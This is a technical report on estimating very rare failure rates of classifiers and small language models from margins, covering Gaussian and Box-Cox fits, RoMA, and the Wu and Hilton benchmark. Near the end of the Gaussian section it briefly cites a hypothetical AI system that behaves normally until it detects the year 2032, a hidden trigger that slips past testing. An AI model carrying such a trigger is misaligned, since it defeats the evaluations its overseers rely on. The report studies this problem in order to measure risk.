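# Estimating rare failure rates of classifiers from their margins: Gaussian, power-transformed and extreme value fits

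## Margins, failure rates and the limits of counting errors

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Its failure rate is the probability that it assigns a randomly drawn input to the wrong class. The usual way to measure this rate is to run the classifier on many inputs and count the mistakes. Counting works well when the rate is one in a hundred, but when it is one in a million, a test of ordinary size will usually contain no mistakes. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use the correct decisions as well, by measuring how close each one came to being wrong and extrapolating from the near misses to the failures.

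Failure rates this low matter when a single failure does great harm or when a system runs very many times. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that if more than a billion people run AI agents continuously, a one-in-a-billion failure can still happen many times.

### Scores, margins and failures

Most modern classifiers are neural networks. The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and outputs the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Engineers usually read these numbers as the network's confidence in each class, but the formula does not guarantee that answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

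The margin of a decision is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The classifier fails when the margin is zero or less. The shortfall, which is the margin with its sign reversed, is often easier to use because larger values are worse and failures lie at the upper end.

Suppose a network for road signs receives a picture of a stop sign and computes logits of 4.0 for "stop", 2.5 for "yield" and 0.5 for "speed limit". The softmax confidences are 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02. The margin is 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5 and the shortfall is −1.5, so the decision is correct. If mud on the sign raises the logit for "yield" to 4.3 and the other logits stay the same, the margin drops to −0.3, the shortfall rises to 0.3, and the network classifies the sign as "yield" with a confidence of 0.57. Margins can also be calculated from softmax confidences, which gives 0.62 for the clean sign.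 Both kinds of margin cross zero at the same point, so they identify the same failures, but they give different distances to failure for correct decisions, and extrapolation depends on those distances.

Other scores of badness also work. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, record the highest confidence that an image classifier gives to any wrong class, and count a failure only when this exceeds a chosen threshold such as 0.6. They exclude less confident errors because a safety-critical system can warn its operator about a low-confidence answer. The muddy stop sign, at 0.57, would not count. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study small language models, which predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one). They pick one token as the unwanted output and measure how far its logit is below the highest logit. The model produces the unwanted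 token when this gap reaches zero. Every version gives each trial a score and sets a level at which the trial counts as a failure. The aim is to estimate the tail probability, which is the chance that the score passes that level.

### What varies from trial to trial

A failure rate is meaningful only if we specify what varies randomly between trials. In an ordinary test set, each trial uses a new input, such as a photograph or an email, drawn at random from some population, and the failure rate describes that population.

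Levy and Katz take one picture, make thousands of copies of it by changing every pixel at random within a small limit, and estimate how often the network misclassifies a copy. The resulting rate applies only to that picture. A network might misclassify one in a billion noisy copies of a clean stop sign and still misclassify one in fifty new signs, because some real signs have stickers on them or are partly hidden by branches.

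With language models, the randomness can come from the prompts or from the model's choice of tokens. Wu and Hilton make the model deterministic, so that the same prompt always yields the same next token, and draw the prompts at random from artificial distributions such as strings of hexadecimal characters or jumbled English words. Yang and colleagues fix the prompt and let the model choose each token at random, as deployed models normally do, so their failure rate is the probability that the bad event occurs in the continuation. If a failure has probability p per query, it occurs at least once in N independent queries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to one when N is several times 1/p.

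No formula converts one of these rates into another. Even within a single arrangement, the rate can change when the population does. Wu and Hilton give this as a reason to care about behaviour too rare to show up in training, because inputs that were rare in training may become common in deployment, particularly if somebody chooses them deliberately.

Whether a margin exists also depends on the arrangement. When a model chooses among classes or picks a single next token, the margin can be computed by subtracting logits, but a long run by an AI agent may have no equivalent. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that issues a combination of tool calls which deletes important data. The deletion either happens or it doesn't. The methods in this report need a number that rises as a harmless run gets closer to the failure, and there is no obvious one in this case.

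### Counting errors

Naive sampling estimates the failure rate as the share of random trials that fail. With n independent trials and a true rate p, the expected number of failures is np, and the standard deviation of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a tiny rate, the error relative to p matters most. It is roughly 1/√(np), so it depends only on the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% takes about a hundred expected failures, or about 100/p trials. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare failures of AI systems, likewise gives a figure of around ten million runs for a rate of 10⁻⁵, and calls that prohibitive even for a single image classifier. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, report that direct measurement at about the same rate can take hundreds of thousands of runs of a language model, which would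 give a much rougher estimate.

Bai, Lam and Engelke (2022), in *Rare-Event Simulation Without Variance Reduction*, estimated a known probability of 1.05 in a million a thousand times, using a million trials each time. The standard deviation of the estimates was as large as the probability itself, and more than 30% of the estimates were exactly zero. That agrees with theory, since the chance of seeing no failures in n trials with failure probability p is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np).

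If no failures occur in n trials, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were p, the probability of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. At any higher rate, n trials would pass without a failure less than one time in twenty. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credit the rule to Hanley and recommend it to surgeons who report complication rates of zero. Drug regulators also use it for side effects that no patient in a trial has shown, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

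Suppose a classifier with a true failure rate of one in a million has made no errors in 10,000 trials. The expected number of errors was 0.01, so there was a 99% chance of seeing none. Even one error would have given an estimated rate of one in 10,000, which is 100 times too high, and more errors would have given a higher estimate still, so no possible outcome gives a sensible estimate. The rule of three gives a correct upper bound of 3 in 10,000, but this is 300 times the true rate. The table shows how many trials it would take to do better at the same true rate.

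| Trials | Expected failures | Relative error of the estimate | Chance of no failures | 95% bound if there are none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1,000% | 99% | 3 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | 1 | 100% | 37% | 3 in a million |
| 3 million | 3 | 58% | 5% | 1 in a million |
| 100 million | 100 | 10% | practically nil | (does not arise) |

In the row for 3 million trials, a run without errors would establish a failure rate of at most one in a million. But a classifier whose rate is exactly one in a million has only a 5% chance of passing this test. For about a three in four chance, it would need a true rate of one in ten million.

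### What margins add

Counting errors discards most of the information in a trial. Suppose two classifiers with logits on the same scale each make 10,000 correct decisions out of 10,000. Classifier A's smallest margin is 3.0, while classifier B has forty margins below 0.1. The rule of three gives both the same upper bound on the failure rate, even though the margins suggest that B is more likely to fail.

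To estimate a failure rate from the margins, we compute the share of trials with a shortfall above a given level, and raise that level towards zero. Suppose that one trial in ten had a shortfall above −4.02, one in a hundred above −2.97, one in a thousand above −2.21, and one in ten thousand, the single worst trial, above −1.58. The data end there, but a curve fitted to these points can be extended to zero, where its height is the estimated failure rate.

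More than one curve can pass through the points. The margin fell by less with each tenfold drop in frequency, by 1.05, then 0.76, then 0.63. If the steps keep shrinking as they do for a normal distribution, the failure rate is about 6 in a hundred million. If they stay at 0.63, it is about 3 in ten million, five times as high. If they shrink fast enough, the margin never reaches zero and the classifier never fails. The 10,000 trials are reasonably consistent with all three possibilities, so choosing between them requires an assumption about the shape of the tail.

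Three such assumptions are common. The Gaussian fit calculates the failure rate from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the shortfalls; Wu and Hilton include a version of it as a simple baseline. The power-transformed fit, which Levy and Katz use when their scores are not normally distributed, raises the scores to a fitted power or takes their logarithms before applying the Gaussian fit. Peaks over threshold, the approach of Bai and colleagues, uses only the worst observations, fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed a high threshold. Extreme value theory justifies this choice of distribution.

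### Accurate estimates and valid bounds

An estimate of the failure rate can be a point estimate or an upper bound, and the two are judged differently. A point estimate is a best guess, judged by its ratio to the true rate. If the true rate is one in a million, an estimate of two in a million is off by a factor of two, which is very good for a rate this low. An upper bound is meant to lie above the true rate. A 95% upper bound is valid if it does so in at least 95% of cases over many repetitions of the whole test.

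An accurate estimate of a failure rate is not necessarily a valid upper bound, or vice versa. An estimate that scatters evenly around the true rate falls below it half the time, so it fails as a 95% upper bound. The number 1 is a valid upper bound on every failure rate but is useless as an estimate. The rule of three is valid whatever the shape of the tail, because it needs only independent trials from the population of interest, but it is very loose when failures are much rarer than 1/n.

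People sometimes confuse upper bounds with estimates. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that when analysts combine several rule-of-three figures, the pessimism compounds beyond the intended 5%. Suppose a tester checks the same 10,000 trials for ten kinds of failure and finds none. Adding up ten bounds of 3 in 10,000 gives 3 in 1,000, although the same data support a bound of 3 in 10,000 for all ten kinds together. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes the related point that upper bounds chosen out of caution can backfire when analysts use them as estimates in later calculations.

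A bound can also be invalid if the tester checks it repeatedly between trials and stops as soon as it falls below the target. Each check is another chance to get a low bound by luck, and an ordinary 95% bound allows for only one. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an anytime-valid bound, which holds at every step of testing at once with the stated confidence, so the developer can stop whenever she likes. The bound applies to the probability that the next output contains a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. This is narrower than the failure rate, which also includes known kinds of failure that developers can often fix or plan for.

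The distinction between estimates and bounds matters in practice because some industries already write tiny probabilities into their rules. The best-known figure comes from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for aircraft makers. A failure condition that would probably destroy the aircraft should have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The number dates from the certification of Concorde, when British regulators put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, attributed a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems, and divided the resulting 10⁻⁷ among an assumed hundred catastrophic failure conditions.

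Nobody verifies such a figure by counting failures, because by the rule of three that would take 3 billion flight hours without one, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers derive it largely by multiplying probabilities. In one of the FAA's examples, a component fails with a probability of 10⁻⁶ per hour, but the failure is dangerous only if a hidden fault is already present. The fault is present one-thousandth of the time, so the probability of a dangerous failure is 10⁻⁹ per hour. The method assumes that failures are independent, and the FAA attaches conditions to its use. Analysts should treat uncertainty in the component rates conservatively. Meeting the number is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. The FAA will also generally not accept that a catastrophe is extremely improbable when a single failure could cause it.

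A neural network is hard to fit into this scheme because it has no parts with separately measured failure rates to multiply. It would have to enter the calculation as one component with one rate. Levy and Katz, who cite the 10⁻⁹ figure, offer their method as a way to estimate that rate from a modest number of samples. If the estimate is ten times too low, the product will be too, and no later step in the calculation will reveal the error. A certifier would therefore want to know how often a method underestimates the true rate, which a point estimate from a fitted curve does not show.

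## Fitting a normal distribution to margins

To fit a Gaussian, the tester runs the classifier on n random inputs, records the shortfall of each decision, and computes the mean and standard deviation of the shortfalls. She then divides the distance from the mean up to zero by the standard deviation to get z, the number of standard deviations between an average decision and a failure. She estimates the failure rate as the normal tail Q(z), the probability that a normally distributed quantity lands more than z standard deviations above its mean. Any statistics library computes Q, and for large z it is close to e^(−z²/2)/(z√(2π)).

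The 10,000 shortfalls in the earlier example match a normal distribution with a mean of −5.30 and a standard deviation of 1.00. Failure is then 5.3 standard deviations above the mean, and Q(5.3) is 5.8 × 10⁻⁸, which gave the estimate of 6 in a hundred million.

If the shortfalls are normal, the fit gives a precise estimate from relatively few trials. The standard error of z is about √((1 + z²/2)/n), which is 0.039 here, and an error that size changes the estimated rate by about 21%. Naive sampling would need nearly 400 million trials to be as precise. But the mean and standard deviation come almost entirely from decisions that were nowhere near failing, so the fit assumes that the same normal distribution continues through a region with no data. Small errors in these parameters also have large effects on the estimated rate. A standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1.0 would raise the estimate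 to 7 × 10⁻⁷, twelve times as high.

### The best case: a linear margin under uniform noise

Suppose we add independent noise, drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, to each of a picture's d pixel values. Suppose also that the margin is linear, meaning that each pixel shifts it by a fixed weight times the noise in that pixel. The margin is then a constant plus a sum of d independent terms. By the central limit theorem, the margin is close to normal when d is large and no single term dominates the sum.

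The central limit theorem guarantees a good fit near the middle of the distribution, but a failure rate depends on the tail. When the weights are equal, we can work out how far into the tail the fit stays good. The noise is symmetric, so the leading correction to the normal distribution comes from the excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are compared with a normal distribution's. The excess kurtosis is −1.2 for a single uniform variable and −1.2/d for the sum of d of them. The true tail at z standard deviations is therefore roughly the normal tail multiplied by exp(−1.2z⁴/(24d)) = exp(−z⁴/(20d)).

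A 32 by 32 pixel colour picture has d = 3,072 values. At 6.3 standard deviations, the normal tail is 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the correction factor is 0.975, so the Gaussian fit is about 2.5% too high. The error reaches a factor of two only at about 14 standard deviations, where the probability is around 10⁻⁴⁶.

The normal distribution eventually fails because it has no upper limit and the shortfall does. The shortfall is largest when every pixel takes its worst value at once, which is 96 standard deviations above the mean for d = 3,072. If we measure the shortfall in units where a single pixel can change it by at most one, the probability of coming within t of the maximum, for t up to 1, is t^d/d!. This is the volume that a flat cut removes from the corner of a d-dimensional cube. The tail therefore becomes a power of t only at probabilities below 1/d!, which is 1/6 for three pixels but about 10⁻⁹³⁸¹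 for 3,072, far below any failure rate of practical interest.

Unequal weights make the fit worse, because the margin then depends mostly on fewer pixels. The correction factor uses (Σwᵢ²)² / Σwᵢ⁴ in place of d, where the wᵢ are the weights. If only 100 pixels matter, all equally, the Gaussian fit at 6.3 standard deviations gives a little over twice the true probability. At this order, the fit always errs on the safe side for uniform noise, overestimating the failure probability because the noise has lighter tails than a normal distribution.

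Chernoff's argument also gives a valid upper bound in this setting. The tail of such a sum never exceeds e^(−z²/2), provided that we calculate the mean and standard deviation exactly from the weights instead of estimating them from a sample. At 6.3 standard deviations the bound is 2.4 × 10⁻⁹, about 16 times the Gaussian estimate. The guarantee is worth the looser figure, at least compared with the rule of three, which would require more than a billion trials without a failure to reach the same bound.

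Real networks are not linear, so *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) bounds the margin with two linear functions, one below it and one above it everywhere in the noise box. If the lower function is positive, so is the margin, so the chance that the lower function is zero or less is an upper bound on the chance of failure against a given wrong class. For normally distributed noise, *PROVEN* computes that chance from the normal tail. For independent, symmetric noise of any shape within the box, it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is much more conservative because it has to cover noise that jumps between the two extremes. If the noise is uniform, the Hoeffding bound is e^(−z²/6), or about 1 in 750 at 6.3 standard deviations.

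This method is more useful when the linear functions enclose the margin tightly. Weng and colleagues compared the largest noise level they could certify with 99.99% probability with the largest that an existing method could certify with certainty. The 99.99% level was 79% higher on a two-layer network with 20 neurons per layer, trained to read handwritten digits, but only 11% higher on a seven-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer, trained on small colour photographs. A likely reason is that most of the slack in the deeper network lies between the linear functions and the true margin, which no assumption about the noise can reduce. A 99.99% guarantee also permits one failure in 10,000, far more than the rates at issue here.

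### A margin that bends

The Gaussian fit can be badly wrong even when the input is exactly normal. Let x be a standard normal variable, and let f(x) be a badness score, with values above 8 counting as failures. Up to x = 3, f(x) = x. Beyond that, the score rises five times as fast, so f(x) = 3 + 5(x − 3).

The score exceeds 8 exactly when x exceeds 4, which has a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The mean of f is 0.0015 and the standard deviation is 1.007, so 8 is 7.94 standard deviations above the mean. The Gaussian fit therefore gives a failure rate of about 10⁻¹⁵, which is too low by a factor of about thirty billion.

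A larger sample wouldn't help, because the fit already uses the exact mean and standard deviation, which estimates would approach with unlimited data. Inspecting a modest sample carefully wouldn't help either. Of 1,000 trials, one or two are likely to fall beyond the bend, and about a quarter of such samples have none. If one trial has x = 3.5, its score is 5.5, which looks like a slightly odd outlier and raises the standard deviation by about 1%. By contrast, counting failures directly would find about three in 100,000 trials.

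This example is plausible for a neural network. The function f(x) equals x + 4·max(0, x − 3), and max(0, ·) is the ReLU, which many networks apply at every neuron. A ReLU neuron that is zero on nearly all inputs and active on a few is enough to produce the bend. A bend can also flatten the score before it reaches the failure level, in which case the Gaussian fit overestimates the failure rate.

In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which an AI system behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If nothing in the test inputs suggests that year, the margins may contain no trace of the failure, and any curve fitted to them would miss it. Hilton uses the example to argue for methods that examine the model's internals.

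### A benchmark with known rates

These examples show what can happen, but not how well the Gaussian fit works on trained networks. Testing this requires knowing the true failure rates. Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, built a benchmark for this by running very small language models a very large number of times.

Wu and Hilton used three transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, with 1, 2 and 4 layers. The models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens and were trained on web text and code. The eight input distributions include strings of hexadecimal characters, several arrangements of Python code, text in capitals, English words and Spanish words. The tokens in a prompt are drawn independently, so most prompts are gibberish. For each model and distribution, they ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts and counted how often each token had the highest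 logit.

The targets were 256 tokens for each model and input distribution, picked at random from those with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. For the hexadecimal strings, only 159 tokens were available on the 2-layer model and 135 on the 4-layer model. In total, there were almost 6,000 rare events with measured rates. Each method then had to estimate these rates with a budget of 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. On average, that many random prompts would produce even the most common targets less than once, and the rarest 0.00007 times.

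Wu and Hilton score an estimate q against the true rate p with the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. The loss is zero when the estimate is exact and depends only on p/q, so a tenfold error counts the same at 10⁻⁵ as at 10⁻⁹. It penalises underestimates far more than overestimates.

| Estimate compared with the true rate | Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|
| 1,000 times too low | 992 |
| 100 times too low | 94 |
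| 10 times too low | 6.7 |
| Exact | 0 |
| 10 times too high | 1.4 |
| 100 times too high | 3.6 |
| 1,000 times too high | 5.9 |

The bent function above would score about thirty billion. A single token with that score among 256 would dominate the average, and an estimate of exactly zero makes the loss infinite.

### Gaussian Logit Difference

The benchmark's version of the Gaussian fit is called Gaussian Logit Difference. For each target token, it computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the gap between the token's logit and the highest logit. A plain Gaussian fit would then report Q(|μ|/σ). Wu and Hilton instead report

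exp(−(aμ/(σ + ε))² + b) + c,

where a, b, c and ε are parameters that they choose to minimise the loss over all the target tokens of a distribution.

The formula is a flexible version of the normal tail. With a = 1/√2 and ε = c = 0, it becomes a constant b times e^(−z²/2), where z is |μ|/σ. The true normal tail also divides by z√(2π), but this only grows from about 11 to 15 as the rate drops from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹, so multiplying by a constant b can approximate the division. The other parameters correct errors shared across tokens. If failures are generally more frequent than a normal distribution predicts, a smaller a shortens all the distances. The floor c prevents implausibly low estimates, and ε limits the effect of very small standard deviations.

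Tuning the four parameters requires a list of similar failures with known true rates, which someone with a new model and a rare failure doesn't have. She could tune them on more common events, whose rates naive sampling can measure, but she would then be assuming that the same settings work for events thousands of times rarer. The benchmark therefore tests a more favourable version of the Gaussian fit than anyone could use in practice.

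### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

Wu and Hilton's other extrapolation method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), uses the model's activations, the 512 numbers that represent the prompt just before the model computes the logits. QLD collects these activations for n random prompts and transforms them so that the 512 numbers are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then picks one direction in the transformed space and splits each set of activations into the part along that direction, a, and the remainder, b.

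The direction points to the nearest set of activations that would make the model output the target token. If the activations were normally distributed, this set would be the most likely of all those that produce the token.

QLD then combines the a from every prompt with the b from every other prompt. From 65,536 prompts this gives about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, as many as the real prompts used to compute the true rates. The estimate is the share of combinations that produce the target token. A sorting trick computes this share without checking every pair.

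Recombining works best when both parts contribute about equally to the failure. If a one-in-a-billion event requires an unusual a and an unusual b, each with a probability of about 1 in 30,000, then 65,536 prompts should contain a couple of each, and recombining will pair them. If the event requires an a so extreme that it occurs once in a billion prompts, the sample won't contain one and recombining doesn't help.

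QLD takes the distributions of a and b from the data, but it also assumes that a and b are independent. The rescaling only makes them uncorrelated, which implies independence if they are jointly normal but not in general. Suppose an unusual a and an unusual b each occur on one prompt in 10,000. QLD would estimate that both occur on one in 100 million. The true rate is one in 10,000 if the same prompts cause both, and zero if they never occur together.

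### Results

Wu and Hilton compared both methods with two kinds of importance sampling, which search for prompts that produce the target token and then correct the estimate for favoring those prompts. The two importance sampling methods did best, with QLD third and Gaussian Logit Difference fourth. The Gaussian method barely beat giving every token in a distribution the same estimate.

Under the Itakura–Saito loss, the best constant estimate is the average of the true rates. If the rates were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, that constant would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ and its average loss would be about 2.4. The constant also stands in for naive sampling, which would give an estimate of zero for nearly every target and so would not distinguish between tokens.

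If the margins' tails were somewhat heavier or lighter than a normal distribution's, to the same degree for every token, the four parameters could have corrected most of the Gaussian fit's error. They evidently could not, and the most natural explanation is that the tails differ from token to token. Two tokens the same number of standard deviations from being produced could then have very different true rates, so z would be a poor predictor of the rate and no single correction would fix the estimates.

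Some of the other methods' estimates were exactly zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted all of those methods' estimates too, passing each estimate x through a curve ax^c + b. They again chose the parameters to minimise the loss against the true rates, fitting a separate curve for each method and distribution. When scoring a token, they used a curve fitted without it, but that curve still depended on the known rates of all the other tokens.

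### The same benchmark without calibration

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object to this use of known rates and score the raw estimates instead. They add a tiny constant to the loss to keep it finite when an estimate is zero, and a parameter that sets how much more an underestimate is penalized than an overestimate. At one setting the two count about equally, and at another the loss is almost the same as Itakura–Saito. The table gives average losses over the eight distributions for QLD, the two importance sampling methods (ITGIS and MHIS), and their own method, GA-AMLS, which moves a population of activations towards the target token in stages.

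| Loss and model | QLD | GA-AMLS | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed, 1 layer | 67 | 17 | 225 | 456 |
| Even-handed, 2 layers | 54 | 51 | 443 | 453 |
| Even-handed, 4 layers | 47 | 28 | 707 | 380 |
| Near Itakura–Saito, 1 layer | 7.9 | 670 | 83,800 | 312,000 |
| Near Itakura–Saito, 2 layers | 2,017 | 20,500 | 338,000 | 285,000 |
| Near Itakura–Saito, 4 layers | 857 | 4,547 | 538,000 | 279,000 |

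Importance sampling, which won Wu and Hilton's comparison, comes last here. It often finds no prompt that produces a very rare token and returns zero, which the calibration curve had raised to a small, harmless number. The penalty for a zero depends on the tiny constant, so its size is somewhat arbitrary and the enormous figures in the two right-hand columns shouldn't be taken literally. But reporting a failure rate of zero is a serious mistake, and calibration had hidden how often importance sampling makes it.

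QLD does well on the near-Itakura–Saito loss because it tends to overestimate. On the 1-layer model, its loss is between 3.8 and 6.2 on every distribution except the hexadecimal strings. An estimate 400 times too high has a loss of about 5, so the overestimates are probably large, and the best constant estimate would have a loss below 5. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public code for QLD, which improved its results, so the original ranking may have slightly understated QLD's performance.

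Parulekar and Liu did not rerun Gaussian Logit Difference, but they did test the assumption of normality inside the network. GA-AMLS needs an assumed distribution for the activations, and its standard version uses Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal one. They tried several distributions on the 2-layer model with hexadecimal strings, using 12 target tokens. With a normal distribution, 11 of the 12 estimates were more than a thousand times too low, compared with one under the standard setting and none under the distribution with the heaviest tails. The sample is small, with one run per token, and the choice of distribution made little difference for English words or for one of the kinds of Python code. So assuming normality can sometimes produce very poor estimates in these models, and a tester who didn't know the true rates would have no direct way to tell when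 it had.

The true rates are themselves estimates from 2³² prompts. A token with a rate of 10⁻⁹ is expected to appear only about four times in that many prompts, so its measured rate has a relative standard error of 48%, compared with under 5% at 10⁻⁷. Parulekar and Liu show that some close comparisons between QLD and their own method change when they drop the least certain tokens, but this noise is far too small to explain thousandfold errors. A bigger limitation is that the largest model has four layers and the prompts are random tokens, so we can't infer from the benchmark how large these errors would be for a modern model on real text.

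### Adding corrections to the normal distribution

One response to these failures is to start with a normal distribution and correct it, as the kurtosis correction did for the linear margin. Cumulants are a series of numbers that describe a distribution's shape. The first two are the mean and the variance. All the later ones are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from normal.

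*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) calculates such corrections from a network's weights, layer by layer, without running any inputs through it. The paper reports that the method's advantage over naive sampling grows as the event gets rarer. But the networks it studies have random weights, simple layers and normally distributed inputs. In wide networks of this kind, each neuron adds up many small and nearly independent contributions, much as the linear margin does, so the distributions stay close to normal and a few corrections remove much of the remaining error. Training can make the distributions less normal by making a network respond strongly to particular features.

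The corrections can do little when a network has a sharp change in its tail. For the bent function, including the terms for its exact third and fourth cumulants raises the estimated failure rate from about 10⁻¹⁵ to about 10⁻¹³. The true rate is still more than a hundred million times the corrected estimate.

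## Fitting a normal distribution after a power transform

When scores are not normal, the tester can also change their scale and still fit a normal distribution. Incomes, for example, are strongly skewed, but their logarithms are close to normal over most of the range. In a power-transformed fit, the tester applies the same increasing function to every score and to the failure level, then fits a Gaussian to the transformed scores. An increasing function preserves order, so a score exceeds the failure level exactly when its transformed value exceeds the transformed level, and the failure rate is the same on both scales.

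### The Box-Cox transform

The usual choice of function is the Box-Cox transform, which turns a positive score x into

(x^λ − 1)/λ if λ ≠ 0, and ln x if λ = 0.

Subtracting one and dividing by λ makes the formula approach ln x smoothly as λ approaches zero, and keeps the function increasing when λ is negative. With λ = 1, the transform only subtracts one, so the result is an ordinary Gaussian fit. Smaller values of λ compress the upper tail more, which suits scores that are skewed upwards. The scores must be positive. Softmax confidences are positive, but the shortfall of a correct decision is negative, so a tester would first have to add a constant to every shortfall, and the resulting estimate would depend on that constant.

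A distribution is power-normal if a Box-Cox transform makes it normal. Freeman and Modarres (2006) show in *Inverse Box-Cox* that this family includes the normal and lognormal distributions, and that the transform parameter λ orders its members by skewness. They also use λ to study how uncertainty about the model affects estimates of upper quantiles. This is the reverse of estimating a tail probability, since they fix the probability and estimate the level.

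The tester normally chooses λ by maximum likelihood, which means taking the value under which the observed scores would have been most probable. For each candidate λ she transforms the n scores, computes the variance s²(λ) of the results, and evaluates

−(n/2) ln s²(λ) + (λ − 1) Σ ln xᵢ.

She keeps the λ with the highest value. Some choices of λ reduce the variance just by squeezing all the scores together. The second term cancels that advantage, so a λ gets a higher value only if it makes the shape of the distribution more normal.

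This formula ignores the fact that transformed scores cannot fall below −1/λ when λ is positive or rise above −1/λ when λ is negative, so they can be exactly normal only when λ is zero. Gonçalves, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Parameters in the Power Normal Distribution*, derives the exact likelihood and compares its estimates with those from Box and Cox's original method. The difference is negligible when the limit lies many standard deviations from the mean. For negative λ, however, the limit determines the shape of the far tail.

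### The tail that each λ implies

If the transformed scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the estimated probability of a score above x is Q(z), where z = ((x^λ − 1)/λ − μ)/σ. For large z, Q(z) falls roughly as e^(−z²/2).

When λ is positive, z grows like x^λ/(λσ), so to leading order the tail probability falls as exp(−c·x^(2λ)), with c = 1/(2λ²σ²). This is a normal tail for λ = 1 and an exponential one for λ = ½, and it gets heavier as λ shrinks. At λ = 0 the tail is lognormal and falls roughly as exp(−(ln x − μ)²/(2σ²)), which is slower than for any positive λ but faster than any negative power of x.

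When λ = −a with a > 0, the transformed score (1 − x^(−a))/a approaches 1/a as x grows but never reaches it. The normal distribution still assigns some probability to values above 1/a, which no score can produce. If the tester ignores this, her estimated failure rate can never drop below that probability, however high she sets the failure level. If she instead truncates the normal distribution at 1/a and rescales it, the probability that a score exceeds x is the probability that its transformed value lies within x^(−a)/a of the limit. When x is large, the normal density hardly changes over such a narrow interval, so the tail probability is roughly proportional to x^(−a), which is a power law.

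The fitted value of λ therefore determines whether the tail is normal, exponential, lognormal or a power law, and most of the scores used to fit it lie in the middle of the distribution. Fitting the middle can produce the wrong tail. For exponential scores, the correct tail requires λ = ½, but maximum likelihood gives about 0.27 however large the sample.

### RoMA

Levy and Katz use the power transform in RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment), their method for estimating how often a classifier misclassifies noisy copies of a single picture.

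1. Make n noisy copies of the picture, changing each pixel by at most ε, and record the highest wrong-class confidence for each copy.
2. Apply the Anderson-Darling test to these scores. If they pass as normal, go to step 4.
3. Otherwise, apply the Box-Cox transform and test again. If the scores still fail, stop and report no result.
4. Make a Gaussian fit and read off the failure rate at the confidence limit (usually 0.6). If step 3 transformed the scores, transform the limit too.

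The Anderson-Darling test measures how far the data depart from a fitted normal curve. At every value, it compares the share of scores below that value with the share the curve predicts. It squares the difference, gives more weight to differences in the tails, and adds up the results. Levy and Katz accept the scores as normal only if the test gives a p-value above 0.15. This is stricter than the usual threshold of 0.05, because it rejects about 15% of normal samples rather than 5%. They choose λ with SciPy, a standard Python package, which uses maximum likelihood by default.

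Their main experiments use VGG16, an image classification network, on the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Only 1,282 of the pictures gave scores that passed as normal without a transform, so most pictures needed one. With a limit of 0.6, ε = 0.04 and 1,000 copies per picture, RoMA completed 90.48% of its queries. It completed 82% in another experiment that varied ε, and failed more often when ε was very small or very large. Levy and Katz suspect that the scores are then nearly uniform, and no power transform can make such scores normal.

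The average estimated failure rate in the first of these experiments ranged from 0.61% for trucks to 2.89% for cats. The standard deviation between cat pictures was 8.8 percentage points, three times the average, so a minority of fragile pictures probably accounts for most of the cats' failures. These rates are high for a study of rare failures. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test pictures per class, so RoMA ran the network on roughly a million noisy copies per class. If the estimates are right, thousands of those copies exceeded the limit in each class, and counting them would have given the class averages without any assumption about the tail.

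If the averages cover only completed queries, they also leave out nearly a tenth of the pictures, and the network may not be as reliable on those as on the rest.

### Two worked examples

In Levy and Katz's first example, the scores of 10,000 noisy copies of a picture have a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059, and they pass as normal without a transform. The limit of 0.6 is (0.6 − 0.499)/0.059 = 1.71 standard deviations above the mean, so the failure rate is about 4.3%. Levy and Katz report a z-score of 1.741 and hence a rate of 4.1%. Rounding in the mean and standard deviation does not quite explain the difference, but it hardly matters at a failure rate this high.

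The picture is an odd illustration of rare failures. The same normal curve implies that the network gives a wrong class more than 0.5 confidence on about half the copies, and it must misclassify all of those. RoMA doesn't count most of these errors because the network's confidence in the wrong class is too low. Even so, around 430 copies should exceed 0.6, which is enough to measure the rate to within about 5% by counting.

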